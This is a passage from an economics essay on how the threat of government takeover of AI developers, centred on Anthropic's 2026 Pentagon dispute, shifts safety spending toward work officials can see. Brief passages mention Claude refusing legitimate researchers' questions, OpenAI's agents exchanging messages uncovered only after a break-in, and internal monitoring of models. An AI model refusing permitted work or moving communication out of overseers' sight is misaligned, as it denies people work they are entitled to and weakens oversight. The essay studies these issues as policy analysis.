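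Anthropic challenged both designations. In August a federal court in California ruled that the first was invalid and that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI policy. On 25 September a panel of the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the second by two votes to one. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) points out that a single government win was enough to create risks for everyone involved. Contractors that rely on Claude face legal trouble unless Anthropic overturns the second ruling.

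Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). On 18 November the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

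The government never carried out its threat to use the Defense Production Act. Exclusion is nearly the opposite of a takeover, since the state gave up access to the model instead of seizing control of it. The department could do without the model because it had other suppliers. By mid-June it claimed to have moved at least two thirds of its AI work off Anthropic's models.

That option would have been much less attractive if every developer had refused the same uses, and for a few days this looked possible. Fortune reported that Altman told his staff OpenAI would push for the same two limits in its own negotiations, and that employees at competing companies signed open letters supporting Anthropic. If all the leading companies had held firm, the government would have had to accept the limits, use weaker models or compel a developer to comply. So although joint safety spending makes a shared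 takeover trigger less likely, joint refusal probably makes compulsion more likely.

Grogan (2026), in *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, interprets the designation as the state taking back its usual role as gatekeeper of strategic technology. In his view, officials were never going to let a company's usage policy decide what the military could do. He expects the government to turn to open-weight models, which it can copy and run itself and which no supplier can withdraw. That would give the state control of capable models without owning a developer. His preprint also argued in March that the valuations of companies like Anthropic no longer made sense, and investors have since disagreed by a wide margin. But his point about open-weight models doesn't depend on that claim, and it is a reason to think the government would more often replace a developer that refuses its terms than seize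 it.

### Limits on customers and spending on safety

Anthropic's refusal cost it business, much as a delayed release would, but it differs from paying for research or testing because a limit on use prevents the state from doing something it wants to do. Better protection of the model weights, or a test for biological weapons knowledge, takes nothing away from the state. In the published accounts of the 2026 dispute, officials object to the limits and to Anthropic's public stance, not to its spending on alignment research or security. In June the complaint was that a safeguard was too weak.

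The appeals court's reasoning blurs this distinction. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the judges relied partly on evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency. The department said it feared loss of life if the model refused to cooperate during an operation. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and this training sometimes makes them refuse legitimate ones too. Anthropic later resolved the problems, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, but the court still considered them.

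The judges also thought it significant that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates to it. A developer needs to be able to send updates to quickly fix a jailbreak like the one in June in a commercial model, but the same ability can make a military customer worry that the supplier will interfere.

The law the California court applied required the government to show a bad motive, and the company had none. But good intentions did not help the company under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, which the appeals court read as requiring only a reasonable belief that the product was a risk. The dissenting judge would have required malicious intent under both laws. Unless the full court adopts that view, a developer can't avoid exclusion by proving that its safety measures were sincere.

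When refusal is the trigger for a takeover, the preemption effect can work against safety. Owners who cared only about keeping control would drop the limits, which would please officials and earn the owners money. They might also make their models refuse government users' requests less often. Neither change requires cutting research or testing, so a developer that feared this kind of takeover could keep its safety budget intact while dropping a rule that keeps its models out of autonomous weapons.

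Anthropic faced real but not overwhelming commercial pressure to give way. The disputed contract was worth about $200 million, or roughly 1 percent of the company's annual revenue, according to a Bloomberg figure that Fortune (2026) cited in March. One fund manager dismissed it as just one contract. Others worried that the designation would force companies with military business to drop Claude, and some investors disliked Amodei's hard line. Axios noted that more than 200 venture investors had put over $60 billion into the company. Amazon's chief executive met Amodei, and two investment firms contacted other shareholders to look for a solution.

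Anthropic refused to drop its limits, and the benefits of refusing partly made up for the harm. Semafor reported that most of the company's fights with the White House had strengthened its reputation for safety among the engineers it was trying to recruit. The California ruling also gave it some legal protection for speaking out. A developer with a weaker reputation, or with the government as its main customer, would find it harder to refuse.

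### Backlash against safety positions

Anthropic warns in its IPO prospectus that it could be "disproportionately or selectively targeted" for its positions on AI safety, according to Political Wire's *Anthropic Warns of Trump Backlash in IPO Filing* (2026), which quotes Axios. Anthropic doesn't name Trump in the prospectus, but it says its public positions, stated values, policy advocacy and executives' statements have already drawn "criticism from influential political figures".

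Anthropic expects such criticism to have practical consequences. Stanciuc, citing Politico, lists investigations, selective enforcement, and worse treatment in government contracts and staff visa decisions. According to *Anthropic verso il Nasdaq* (2026), an Italian account of the prospectus, being targeted could also affect which models the company releases, where it operates, whom it serves and whether its partners stay. If officials influenced a company's releases this way, that would be a mild form of takeover.

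The company says it has supported political groups and spoken out on AI policy, and that it nonetheless expects to continue. Managers who thought only about takeover risk would presumably say less. They may believe their advocacy will eventually bring rules that bind their competitors too, or they may value it for its own sake. They may also expect less political damage than the passage suggests, since lawyers have good reason to list every risk.

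The passage concerns speech more than spending. Nothing in the reported wording suggests that a developer would anger officials by doubling its alignment research without any public statement. But speech and spending are hard to separate at Anthropic, which explains its research to the public as part of its case for regulation. The passage therefore gives any company a reason to talk about safety less, though it gives a quieter company no reason to cut its safety budget.

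Critics think Anthropic has made its conflict with the government worse than necessary. A Semafor column argued that a compromise was available in each dispute, and that smart companies usually play down their differences with the government. In late June Fortune (2026) described the designation and the export controls as a potentially existential risk to the company, then valued at $965 billion. Less than five months later Anthropic was seeking a valuation of $1.4 trillion, so investors evidently didn't think the conflict had ruined it. They may have been confident partly because Commerce lifted the controls quickly.

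### Wealth and rescue

Safety spending doesn't address the demands of voters who want a share of AI companies' profits. Some proposals would have the federal government take stock in the companies for a national wealth fund, or pay taxpayers a dividend from their revenue. A developer that spent an extra billion dollars on alignment would be almost as attractive a target, because it would have only about a billion dollars less.

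Much of the public anger concerns electricity, land and jobs. By August 2026, candidates from both parties had spent more than $35 million on ads against data centres, and nearly 8 percent of video ads mentioned data centres, up from 1 percent a year earlier, according to Engadget's *Anthropic's political problem will get worse before it gets better*. A Republican Party memo warned that Senator Jon Husted of Ohio could lose his seat over his record on data centres. A company that feared this anger would do better to pay for its own power supply than to hire more safety researchers.

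The state might also step in because a developer had failed. In August the security expert Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders made the case for this in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*. They argue that models cost a lot to train, lose their value within months and compete with free ones that are only slightly behind. If the companies collapsed, Schneier and Sanders would turn the product teams into national laboratories and run the computing centres like public utilities. They would not compensate executives or investors generously, and they would align pay with the civil service.

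Anthropic doesn't look close to collapse. It reported a net loss of $80 billion for the first half of 2026, but thezvi explains that most of this came from accounting rules that record a rise in the company's own value as a loss. He calculates that it had $131 billion on hand and had taken in $3.9 billion more cash than it spent. If revenue falls, its commitments to buy about $800 billion of computing power are a much greater danger than its safety spending.

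Even if a government rescue became more likely, safety spending would barely change. By the time the government stepped in, the shares would have lost most of their value, so the owners would have little left to protect from the state. Before then, fear of bankruptcy would give them a reason to cut every cost that didn't bring in revenue, including much safety research, whether or not they expected a rescue.

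Schneier and Sanders also suggest that public ownership would return both companies to their founding purpose of developing AI safely for everyone. Founders who agreed would lose less from a takeover than the share price implies, so they would have less reason to spend money preventing one.

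## How the mix of safety work shifts toward what officials can see

Owners who want to avoid nationalization have to convince officials that their models are under control, and officials can respond only to the work they know about. A published policy or an outside audit may reassure them sooner than a year of careful research on deceptive models. Expecting a takeover can therefore change which kinds of safety work a company does, as well as how much it spends.

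Safety work is visible if officials and the public can observe it, as with published policies, outside audits and announced delays. It is hidden if outsiders can't judge its amount or quality, as with much alignment research and the monitoring of models inside the company.

### Rewarding one task out of two

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) explain in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* why it can be a mistake to reward people for the part of their job that is easy to measure. Their main example is a teacher who earns a bonus for pupils' test scores. The bonus encourages the teacher to spend more time on the basic skills in the test and less on creative thinking and writing, which the school also wants pupils to learn. As a result, scores may rise while the pupils' education gets worse.

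In their model, the school chooses the bonus and the teacher then divides effort between the two tasks. If nobody can measure thinking skills, the best bonus for basic skills is

(B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) / [1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)]

B₁ and B₂ are how much the school gains from a little more effort on basic skills and on thinking skills, respectively. The C terms describe how tiring the work is, and C₁₂/C₂₂ is how much effort the teacher takes away from thinking skills for each extra unit spent on basic skills. The denominator lowers the bonus when test scores are noisy (σ²) and the teacher dislikes risk (r). If the teacher doesn't mind risk, r is zero and only the numerator matters.

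Suppose B₁ is 10, B₂ is 8, and each extra hour on basic skills takes half an hour from thinking skills. The best bonus is 10 − 4 = 6. If B₂ were 20, the best bonus would be zero, and the school should pay a fixed salary even though it can measure basic skills perfectly well. If C₁₂ had the opposite sign, practising basic skills would make it easier to teach thinking skills. If each extra hour on basic skills then added half an hour to thinking skills, the best bonus with the original values would be 14.

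Holmstrom and Milgrom use the same reasoning to explain why homeowners rarely pay builders extra for finishing on time. Courtesy and attention to detail are harder to measure than delays, and a builder in a hurry would neglect them. Contracts for commercial buildings often do reward punctuality, because commercial buyers can specify and check the quality of the work.

A government that might take over AI developers that look dangerous unintentionally gives them a similar bonus for safety work. The bonus is a better chance of keeping the company, and developers get most of it from work that officials can see. Officials couldn't reliably reward hidden work even if they wanted to, because most of it can't be written into an enforceable contract.

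### A company with two kinds of safety work

The cut effect and the preemption effect can change both hidden and visible safety work at once. Suppose a company facing no takeover risk spends $1 billion on hidden safety work, which makes its products more reliable. It spends nothing on visible work, because customers don't care about it.

Now suppose a takeover has a 30 percent chance of happening and would cost the owners $400 billion, and the state would pay nothing for hidden work. With the same square-root formulas, the owners cut spending on hidden work to about $0.5 billion and start spending $1 billion on visible work, which lowers the chance of a takeover by half a percentage point.

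| | Hidden work | Visible work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No takeover risk | $1 billion | $0 | $1 billion |
| 30 percent risk, no limit on staff | $0.5 billion | $1 billion | $1.5 billion |
| 30 percent risk, only $1 billion of qualified staff and computing power | $0.33 billion | $0.67 billion | $1 billion |

In the second row, total spending rises by 50% while hidden work falls by 50%. Someone who saw only the total would probably conclude the company had become more careful.

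Whether the public is safer depends on how much the visible work reduces risk. Suppose the first billion dollars of hidden work lowers the chance of a serious accident by 2 percentage points, again with diminishing returns. Cutting that work to $0.5 billion then raises the chance by about 0.6 points. To make up for this, the new visible work must lower the chance by at least as much, or about 30 percent of the reduction from the first billion dollars of hidden work.

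The third row adds the competition between tasks that Holmstrom and Milgrom studied. Few people can do this work well, and a company may not be able to hire more of them quickly. If visible and hidden work must share the same $1 billion of people and computing power, hidden work falls to a third of a billion dollars. Visible work would then have to be about half as effective as hidden work to leave the public no worse off.

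The example leaves out one reason to keep doing hidden work. Preventing an accident also prevents any takeover it would have caused, whether or not officials know about the work. If one serious accident in twenty led to a takeover, the first $1 billion of hidden work would lower takeover risk by 0.1 percentage points, which is worth $400 million to the owners. Hidden work in the second row would then fall only to about $0.8 billion. If more than about one accident in thirteen led to a takeover, the owners would spend more on hidden work than they did with no takeover risk at all.

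The shift toward visible safety work should be strongest when owners think officials respond to appearances rather than accidents. The mild official response to the break-in at Hugging Face gives owners some reason to think an accident without deaths wouldn't lead the government to take over their company.

### What officials can check

*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) lists public records where an outsider could look for evidence of many kinds of safety work. Results of red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) appear in system cards, the documents that developers publish about a model's abilities, tests and risks. Certification bodies list certificates in their directories, and governments publish some incident reports. These records show that a company did something, but they often contain much less information about how well it did it.

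| Safety work | What officials can check | What they usually can't check |
|---|---|---|
| Published safety framework | Its thresholds and promises | Whether managers will keep to it under pressure |
| System card | The tests and results the developer reports | How hard the testers tried, and what they left out |
| Outside evaluation | What the evaluators found | Models and records the evaluators didn't see |
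| Announced pause | Whether training or sales stopped | How well the company used the time |
| Security certification | The certificate and what it covers | Whether a skilled foreign spy would fail |
| Interpretability and alignment research | Published papers | The quality of the work, and whether the company uses it |
| Internal monitoring | Very little | How many warnings staff investigate |

Interpretability researchers examine the computations inside a model to work out how it reaches its answers. Specialists can judge a published paper, but an official would find it hard to tell whether the company had put its best people on the problem or whether the method worked on its newest model. Internal monitoring is even harder to see. Outsiders learned about the messages between OpenAI's agents only after the break-in at Hugging Face.

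A shift toward outside evaluation probably does the least harm. Evaluators can find dangers that the developer missed or preferred not to look for, and preparing for them may improve the developer's own testing, which would make the two tasks complements in Holmstrom and Milgrom's terms. A system card can have a similar effect because the developer has to run tests before reporting the results, but only if managers are prepared to delay or change a model when the results are bad.

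Security certification is useful against ordinary thieves. But the most widely used standard, ISO 27001, covers how a company manages its security risks, and a company can meet it without being able to stop a foreign intelligence service. An announced pause prevents some harm if the model would otherwise have gone on sale too early, but if the company merely waits and then carries on, the pause only postpones the danger.

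A published framework is the easiest of these to use for show, because writing a promise costs far less than keeping it. It can still influence behaviour, because staff can quote a written rule to managers they think are ignoring it.

### Whether companies keep their promises

Companies began publishing these frameworks in September 2023, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Sixteen companies promised to publish one at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined later. In February 2025, The Midas Project (2025), a group that tracks AI companies' promises, reported that most of the original sixteen had not met every part of the commitment. It named Meta, xAI and the French developer Mistral AI among them. Some caught up later, and Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated a framework during 2025.

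*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) judged twelve of these frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The highest score, Anthropic's, was 34 percent. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found fuller frameworks at five leading American developers but said that they had "weak teeth". Some lacked numerical thresholds, genuinely independent audits or a clear statement of who decides.

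A company can also withdraw a promise. In February 2026 Semafor reported that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The Future of Life Institute, which otherwise rated Anthropic's framework as comparatively detailed, urged it to reverse changes in the new version. Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* blames investors, arguing that they won't tolerate commitments that reduce their returns and that even a company founded to promote safety needs their money to keep up. If so, companies are most likely to drop the promises that reduce returns the most. Anthropic still postponed a model's pretraining nine months later, despite the weaker pledge.

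*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examines whether sixteen companies kept the eight commitments they made to the Biden administration in 2023 and 2024, which included testing their models, protecting model weights and reporting publicly on risks. The researchers divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and searched the companies' own publications up to the end of 2024 for evidence that they had done each thing. Two researchers scored every answer separately and agreed on about three quarters of them before discussing the rest.

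The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored 83 percent, Anthropic 80 percent and Apple, which signed a year after the first companies, only 13 percent. Every company published information about what its models can do, which helps to sell them, but only Anthropic said it had a programme to detect insider threats, meaning employees who might steal or sabotage its models. Companies averaged 17 percent on protecting model weights, and eleven scored zero.

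This is roughly what we would expect if companies concentrated on what outsiders can see, but the scoring method partly produces the pattern. A company that protected its weights well and kept quiet about it scored zero. Wang and colleagues note that publishing every detail of a security system could help a thief. They also gave credit whenever a company took a constructive step toward a promise, even if it also acted against that promise. The scores therefore describe visible work and don't show how much hidden work the companies did. They also predate the takeover threats of 2026, so they can't show how companies responded to those threats.

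Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for safety, averaged 74 percent, and the other companies 41 percent. This gap could exist even if the association doesn't make its members safer, because they include the largest developers, which have more staff to write documents, and the association publishes guidance that helps them comply. Testing whether members of such a group are safer would require a measure of harm that doesn't come from the companies' descriptions of their own practices. Nobody has one for AI, but researchers had one for the chemical industry.

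### Responsible Care

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. It damaged the reputation of every chemical company, because most of the public didn't distinguish between them. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990. In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, whose members produced most of the industry's output, adopted a programme called Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership.

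The programme had ten principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices between them. The codes specified practices rather than results. A member had to work continually to reduce waste, for example, but it set its own target and could comply by using less office paper or by redesigning a factory. Each company assessed its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the result, which no outsider had to check. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes but had never done so.

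King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), tested whether the programme reduced pollution. American factories must report their releases of toxic chemicals to the Environmental Protection Agency whether or not they belong to the association. The study used reports from 3,606 plants, belonging to about 1,500 companies, from 1987 to 1996. It gave more weight to more toxic chemicals and compared each plant with others of similar size in the same part of the industry.

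Companies that polluted more than similar companies were more likely to be members. After the programme began, members reduced their relative emissions more slowly than non-members. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, but after 1990 the yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members and only about 2 points among members.

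King and Lenox think some companies used membership as a "smoke screen". A company with a poor record could join, look like every other member and face less pressure to improve. Non-members had no such protection, and the programme may have drawn more attention to them.

The evidence that the programme made members worse is inconclusive. When the researchers compared each company only with its own record, which removes lasting differences between companies, the gap was no longer statistically significant. That comparison depends on the few companies that joined or left during the period. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier at the start. The study shows fairly well that the programme had no benefit, because none of its estimates suggests that members improved faster.

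Because companies choose whether to join the programme, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, used circumstances at a company's other plants to separate the effect of membership from the reasons for joining. For example, local pressure over a chemical company's plant in New Jersey may lead the company to join, which makes its plant in Louisiana a member too, although nothing about Louisiana has changed. The researchers found no fall in pollution relative to comparable plants outside the programme. In some versions of the test, toxicity-weighted air pollution per employee rose by 7 to 9 percent. With more plants, they later estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by an average of 15.9 percent.

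The industry responded by adding outside checks. An industry representative told the Duke Chronicle that a modern management system had replaced the old codes and that a new security programme included third-party verification (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002). From 2005 the association required all members to have outside certification.

Third-party certification seems to have made little difference. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (2019) found no statistically detectable effect on emissions at 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 plants over the same years. Serious accidents are rare, so their study could have missed a modest improvement. The association, now called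 the American Chemistry Council, advertises reductions in several kinds of pollution and says that nearly 1,200 plants undergo third-party audits (*Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers*, 2025). Its figures cover only its own members, so they don't show whether other plants did equally well.

### Monitoring that could make display costly

King and Lenox concluded that an industry programme probably needs penalties imposed by "informed outsiders". They contrasted Responsible Care, the chemical industry's programme, with the nuclear operators' institute, INPO. INPO twice gave the federal regulator its assessment of a plant. The regulator then did its own inspection, and in one case it ordered the plant to shut down. INPO membership therefore didn't protect a badly run plant. The certifiers of chemical plants could inform the association, but there was no comparable regulator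 to close a plant that failed.

The White House accord of September 2026 looks more like Responsible Care after 2005 than like INPO, because it provides for outside auditors but no enforceable penalty. The threat of a takeover might serve as the penalty, but officials would hardly nationalize a company for ignoring half the warnings from its monitoring system, and the company knows this. A smaller penalty, such as delaying the next model's release, would be more credible.

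What auditors check matters as much as the penalty. Responsible Care's codes concerned management practices, and a company can follow a practice without reducing its emissions. An auditor who only checks that an AI developer has a monitoring policy would learn little. A better test would be to plant misbehaviour in the developer's internal systems without warning and see whether staff notice it. The developer couldn't pass reliably without monitoring its models well every day.

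Embedded evaluators could make some hidden work visible, because they could see how many warnings staff investigate and how much computing power alignment research receives. In the example, the state's implicit bonus would then reward some of the work that owners had been cutting. But the evaluators would need to be free to report to officials, and the company shouldn't be able to replace them for doing so.

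Some research would remain impossible to judge even from inside the company. Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest protecting such work by assigning it to different people from those who do measured tasks, and giving them fixed pay. A developer could have one team handle auditors and system cards, and another do long-term research with its own staff and computing power. This would stop researchers from drifting toward work that impresses officials, but it wouldn't stop the owners from moving money between the teams. To prevent that, a government could require a minimum share of computing power for safety research, which evaluators could check in the company's records, though a company could still meet the requirement with poor research.

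Officials could also give less credit for visible safety work. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that an employer can encourage unmeasured work by reducing the reward for competing tasks. If officials gave little credit for long policy documents, developers would have less reason to assign their best researchers to write them. This would increase hidden work only where the two kinds of work compete for the same people. Otherwise, as in the second row of the example, the company would stop doing the visible work and still spend half a billion dollars on hidden work.

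## How compensation, liability and timing change the answer

Two developers that face the same chance of a takeover may make opposite decisions about safety if the owners of one expect a fair price for their company and the owners of the other expect very little. The decisions also depend on who would pay for later accidents, how soon the takeover might come, and whether anyone would keep using the company's research.

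### What the state pays for

In the basic model, a 30 percent chance of a takeover cut safety spending from $1 billion to $0.49 billion, because the state paid nothing for safety work. If the state paid half of what the work was worth to the owners, they would keep spending until 0.7/√s + 0.15/√s = 1, which gives $0.72 billion. If it paid the full amount, they would spend $1 billion again.

That is still only the amount that is best for the owners, because compensation for their losses doesn't include the benefit to other people. To get more safety work, the government would have to pay the owners more for it than they could have earned from it. If it paid twice what they could have earned, the owners in the example would spend $1.69 billion.

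Compensation also weakens the preemption effect, because owners who expect a higher price have less to lose. In the earlier example, owners who would lose $400 billion in a takeover spent $1 billion to make it less likely. They would spend $0.25 billion if better compensation halved their loss, and nothing if it covered the whole loss.

If the state pays in full for the company, including its safety work, it therefore removes both effects. If it pays well for the company but pays the same amount however safe the models are, it removes only the preemption effect. The table shows what happens if a company is worth $1.4 trillion, the risk starts at 30 percent, and the same safety work both earns money and lowers the risk.

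| What the owners expect the state to pay | Their loss from a takeover | Safety spending |
|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion, regardless of safety work | $400 billion | $2.89 billion |
| $1.2 trillion, regardless of safety work | $200 billion | $1.44 billion |
| $1.4 trillion, regardless of safety work | About zero | $0.49 billion |
| Full value, including safety work | Zero | $1 billion |

Raising the expected payment from $1 trillion to $1.4 trillion cuts safety spending by five sixths, to $0.49 billion. The drop is this large only because the example assumes a strong preemption effect. If safety work lowered the risk of nationalization a tenth as much, spending would fall from $0.64 billion to the same $0.49 billion.

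### What "just compensation" would cover

Just compensation usually starts from the market price. Bernie Sanders proposed that the federal government take half the stock of the major AI companies, on the grounds that they built their models from humanity's collective knowledge without paying for it. Somin (2026), a law professor, argues in *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms* that the government would have to pay for half a company, just as it would for a whole one or for half a house.

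Owners who feared that Congress might take half the stock anyway, without paying, would expect to keep only half the return on their safety work if that happened. With a 30 percent chance of this, the owners in the basic model would spend $0.72 billion, the same as if the state took everything and paid them half the value of the work. The $700 billion they stood to lose would normally be a strong reason to prevent the seizure, but safety work can't resolve a complaint about where the training data came from.

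If the government does pay the market price, it pays for safety work only to the extent that investors know about it. According to Goble's *Socialism Promises Equality. Fascism Demands Obedience. Both Oppose Liberty*, Anthropic sold 980 million shares to the public at $83 each on 18 November. A court would now have that price to start from. It reflects the revenue from reliable models, but is unlikely to include much for an unfinished research programme that investors know nothing about.

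Even if investors valued the safety programme correctly, its effect on the share price would be hard to detect. In the example, $1 billion of safety spending adds $2 billion, or about 0.14 percent, to the value of a $1.4 trillion company. Anthropic's shares rose by more than a hundred times that percentage on 30 November alone. They closed that day 44 percent above their lowest earlier price, so a court's choice of valuation date could affect compensation far more than the programme.

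Fear of a takeover can also lower the market price beforehand. Suppose investors see a 30 percent chance of a takeover and expect the state to pay 80 percent of the market price. They will pay only about 92 percent of what the company would be worth if it were sure to stay independent. If the takeover happens, the state pays 80 percent of that lower price, so the owners receive about 74 percent of the company's independent value. Courts could correct for this by estimating what the price would have been without the fear, but that estimate could be disputed.

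### Taking control without buying the company

Porcaro suggests that the government could seize only Anthropic's two control shares, which would leave ordinary shareholders with their stock and perhaps no payment. He thinks their claim to compensation would be surprisingly weak. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors may put the company's purpose ahead of profit. Its prospectus also warns that the Long-Term Benefit Trust may act against shareholders' financial interests. A government could argue that investors who accepted this risk from the trustees also accepted it from anyone else who held the trustees' share.

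The government would still have to pay something for the control shares, and there is no good market price for control. Porcaro notes that Alphabet's non-voting shares trade at a slight discount to the ordinary voting ones. But the ordinary voting shares don't give their holders control of Alphabet, because the founders and other leaders hold shares with ten votes each.

If the state took control of an AI developer but left shareholders their ownership, safety spending would probably fall less than under full nationalization without payment. Suppose Anthropic would be worth $1 trillion under state-appointed directors, instead of $1.4 trillion, and safety work lost value in the same proportion. Shareholders would still earn about 71 percent of the return on that work after a seizure because they would still own the company. With a 30 percent risk of seizure and no preemption effect, they would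 want Anthropic to spend $0.84 billion on safety, compared with $0.49 billion if a seizure would cost them everything. The uncompensated loss of $400 billion would also give them a strong reason to prevent the seizure.

The founders would have a further reason to avoid a seizure, because they would lose their control of Anthropic in exchange for a payment that might be small. According to thezvi, they will largely run the company indefinitely through the Class F share, and with the employees' support they can overrule the trust. Safety spending could protect their control against only some of Porcaro's possible reasons for a seizure, such as a biological weapon made in the company's own laboratory, but not against a new war or a political quarrel.

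### Who pays for accidents after a takeover

When the state buys all of a company's shares, the company's legal liabilities come with them. The former owners lose nothing if one of its models causes an accident a year later, even if they could have prevented it.

Suppose a safety project costs $1.5 billion and lowers the chance of a $20 billion liability by 10 percentage points. It saves the owners $2 billion on average, so they pay for it. If there is a 30 percent chance that the state will take over before any accident, the project saves them only $1.4 billion, and they drop it.

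A buyer who could see the danger would pay less, so the owners would have the same reason as before to reduce it. Private buyers who can't see it often hold back part of the price for a year or two in case hidden problems emerge. A government could do the same with compensation and release the money if the models built before the takeover caused no serious harm. This would reward good safety work without anyone having to inspect it. However, courts might object to delaying compensation that the Constitution guarantees, and the former owners would blame any accident on the state-appointed managers.

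Liability gives owners a reason to prevent harm only if the company could pay for it. Legal scholars call a company judgement-proof if its assets wouldn't cover the harm it might cause. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) asked which AI developers would be judgement-proof against a $20 billion claim, roughly the most that commercial insurers would cover for one company. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could pay easily, since each had net assets in the hundreds of billions. Some smaller start-ups would probably go bankrupt. OpenAI and Anthropic might survive by raising more money, if the claim didn't frighten their investors.

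Anthropic was then valued at about $60 billion. By October 2026 it had $131 billion on hand, according to thezvi, so a $20 billion claim would take about 15 percent of its money. Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* reports that Anthropic can't cancel about 80 percent of its commitments to buy computing power, so in a crisis, accident victims might have to compete with its suppliers. Still, its owners could lose money from an accident of this size, and a takeover could relieve them of that loss.

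Even without the prospect of nationalization, a company has too little incentive to spend on preventing disasters that would cost more than it is worth. Common Dreams points out that limited liability rests on the assumption that insurance or regulation will deal with the costs the company can't pay, and that nobody can pay for a catastrophe afterwards. Trout finds that existing insurance probably covers most small AI accidents, such as false answers from a chatbot, but almost certainly excludes the failure of critical infrastructure.

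Trout doubts that liability mainly drives AI companies, and puts more weight on the race for market share. Trout thinks Sam Altman and Elon Musk wouldn't behave differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion in cash in case of an accident. Trout had earlier thought the industry's main problem was judgement-proofness, meaning that companies couldn't pay for all the harm they might cause. If the new view is right, owners wouldn't cut much safety work just because the state would inherit their liabilities. But the view rests partly on intuition about two unusual men, and directors who answer to ordinary shareholders may take a $20 billion claim more seriously.

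A takeover after an accident can also work like a rescue. Economists use the term "charity hazard" for the carelessness that comes from expecting the government to cover one's losses. Trout argues that it could arise in AI if a disaster were big enough to force an emergency response and the industry seemed too important to fail, which looks increasingly likely. Who bears the cost of the accident depends on the date at which the state values the company. Suppose an accident creates $300 billion of claims and the company's value falls from $1.4 trillion to $1.1 trillion. If the state pays $1.1 trillion, the owners bear the cost. If it pays the pre-accident value of $1.4 trillion, the cost falls on taxpayers, and the owners had no financial reason to prevent the accident.

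Hidden liabilities can reverse the preemption effect. Suppose investors value a company at $1.4 trillion, but its managers know of a flaw in a released model that will probably cost it $500 billion. The company is really worth $900 billion. If the state offered $1 trillion and took on the liabilities, the owners would gain $100 billion, so they would have no financial reason to prevent the takeover. The owners of the most dangerous developer might therefore be the most willing to sell.

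### Years until the return arrives

The basic model has a single decision and a single chance of a takeover, but in reality the risk recurs every year and safety work pays off at different speeds. Suppose a safety project would bring the owners a benefit m every year for as long as they kept the company. If they discount future money at a rate r, and each year the state takes over without compensation with probability λ, the project is worth

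m / (r + λ)

With a discount rate r of 10 percent and no takeover risk, a safety investment that returns 1m a year indefinitely is worth 10m. If the annual takeover risk λ is 15 percent and the developer would receive no compensation, the investment is worth only 4m. Chinese farmers who risked losing their land faced the same calculation when deciding whether to use manure.

The risk of nationalization reduces a project's value more when the project brings no benefit for the first three years, because the owners may lose the company before the benefits begin. The formula then includes an extra factor, e^(−3(r + λ)). With a 15 percent risk, the project's value falls by about three quarters, from 7.4m to 1.9m.

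| Yearly takeover risk | Benefit starts now and lasts | Benefit starts after three years and lasts | Benefit starts now and lasts about a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10m | 7.4m | 0.91m |
| 2 percent | 8.3m | 5.8m | 0.89m |
| 15 percent | 4m | 1.9m | 0.80m |

The last column applies to a filter that developers must rebuild for each new generation of models. Even a high takeover risk reduces the filter's value by only about an eighth, so owners have little reason to neglect it.

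A yearly risk of 15 percent means a more than 50 percent chance of a takeover within five years, far more than the evidence on full state ownership supports. At a yearly risk of 2 percent, the five-year chance is about 10 percent, and the slow project loses about a fifth of its value. That loss could still stop owners from funding long-term alignment research that was only just worth the money.

Impatient owners react less to the takeover risk because they already discount the future heavily. Trout argues that start-ups neglect rare disasters because they must keep growing quickly or lose their investors. If such a company's discount rate is 30 percent, a 15 percent takeover risk reduces the value of a lasting benefit by a third, compared with 60 percent at a 10 percent discount rate. The company spends little on long-term safety research with or without the risk.

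Compensation matters more when the risk of nationalization recurs each year. At a yearly risk of 15 percent, a lasting benefit would be worth 4m without compensation and 7m if the state paid half of a project's remaining value when it took over.

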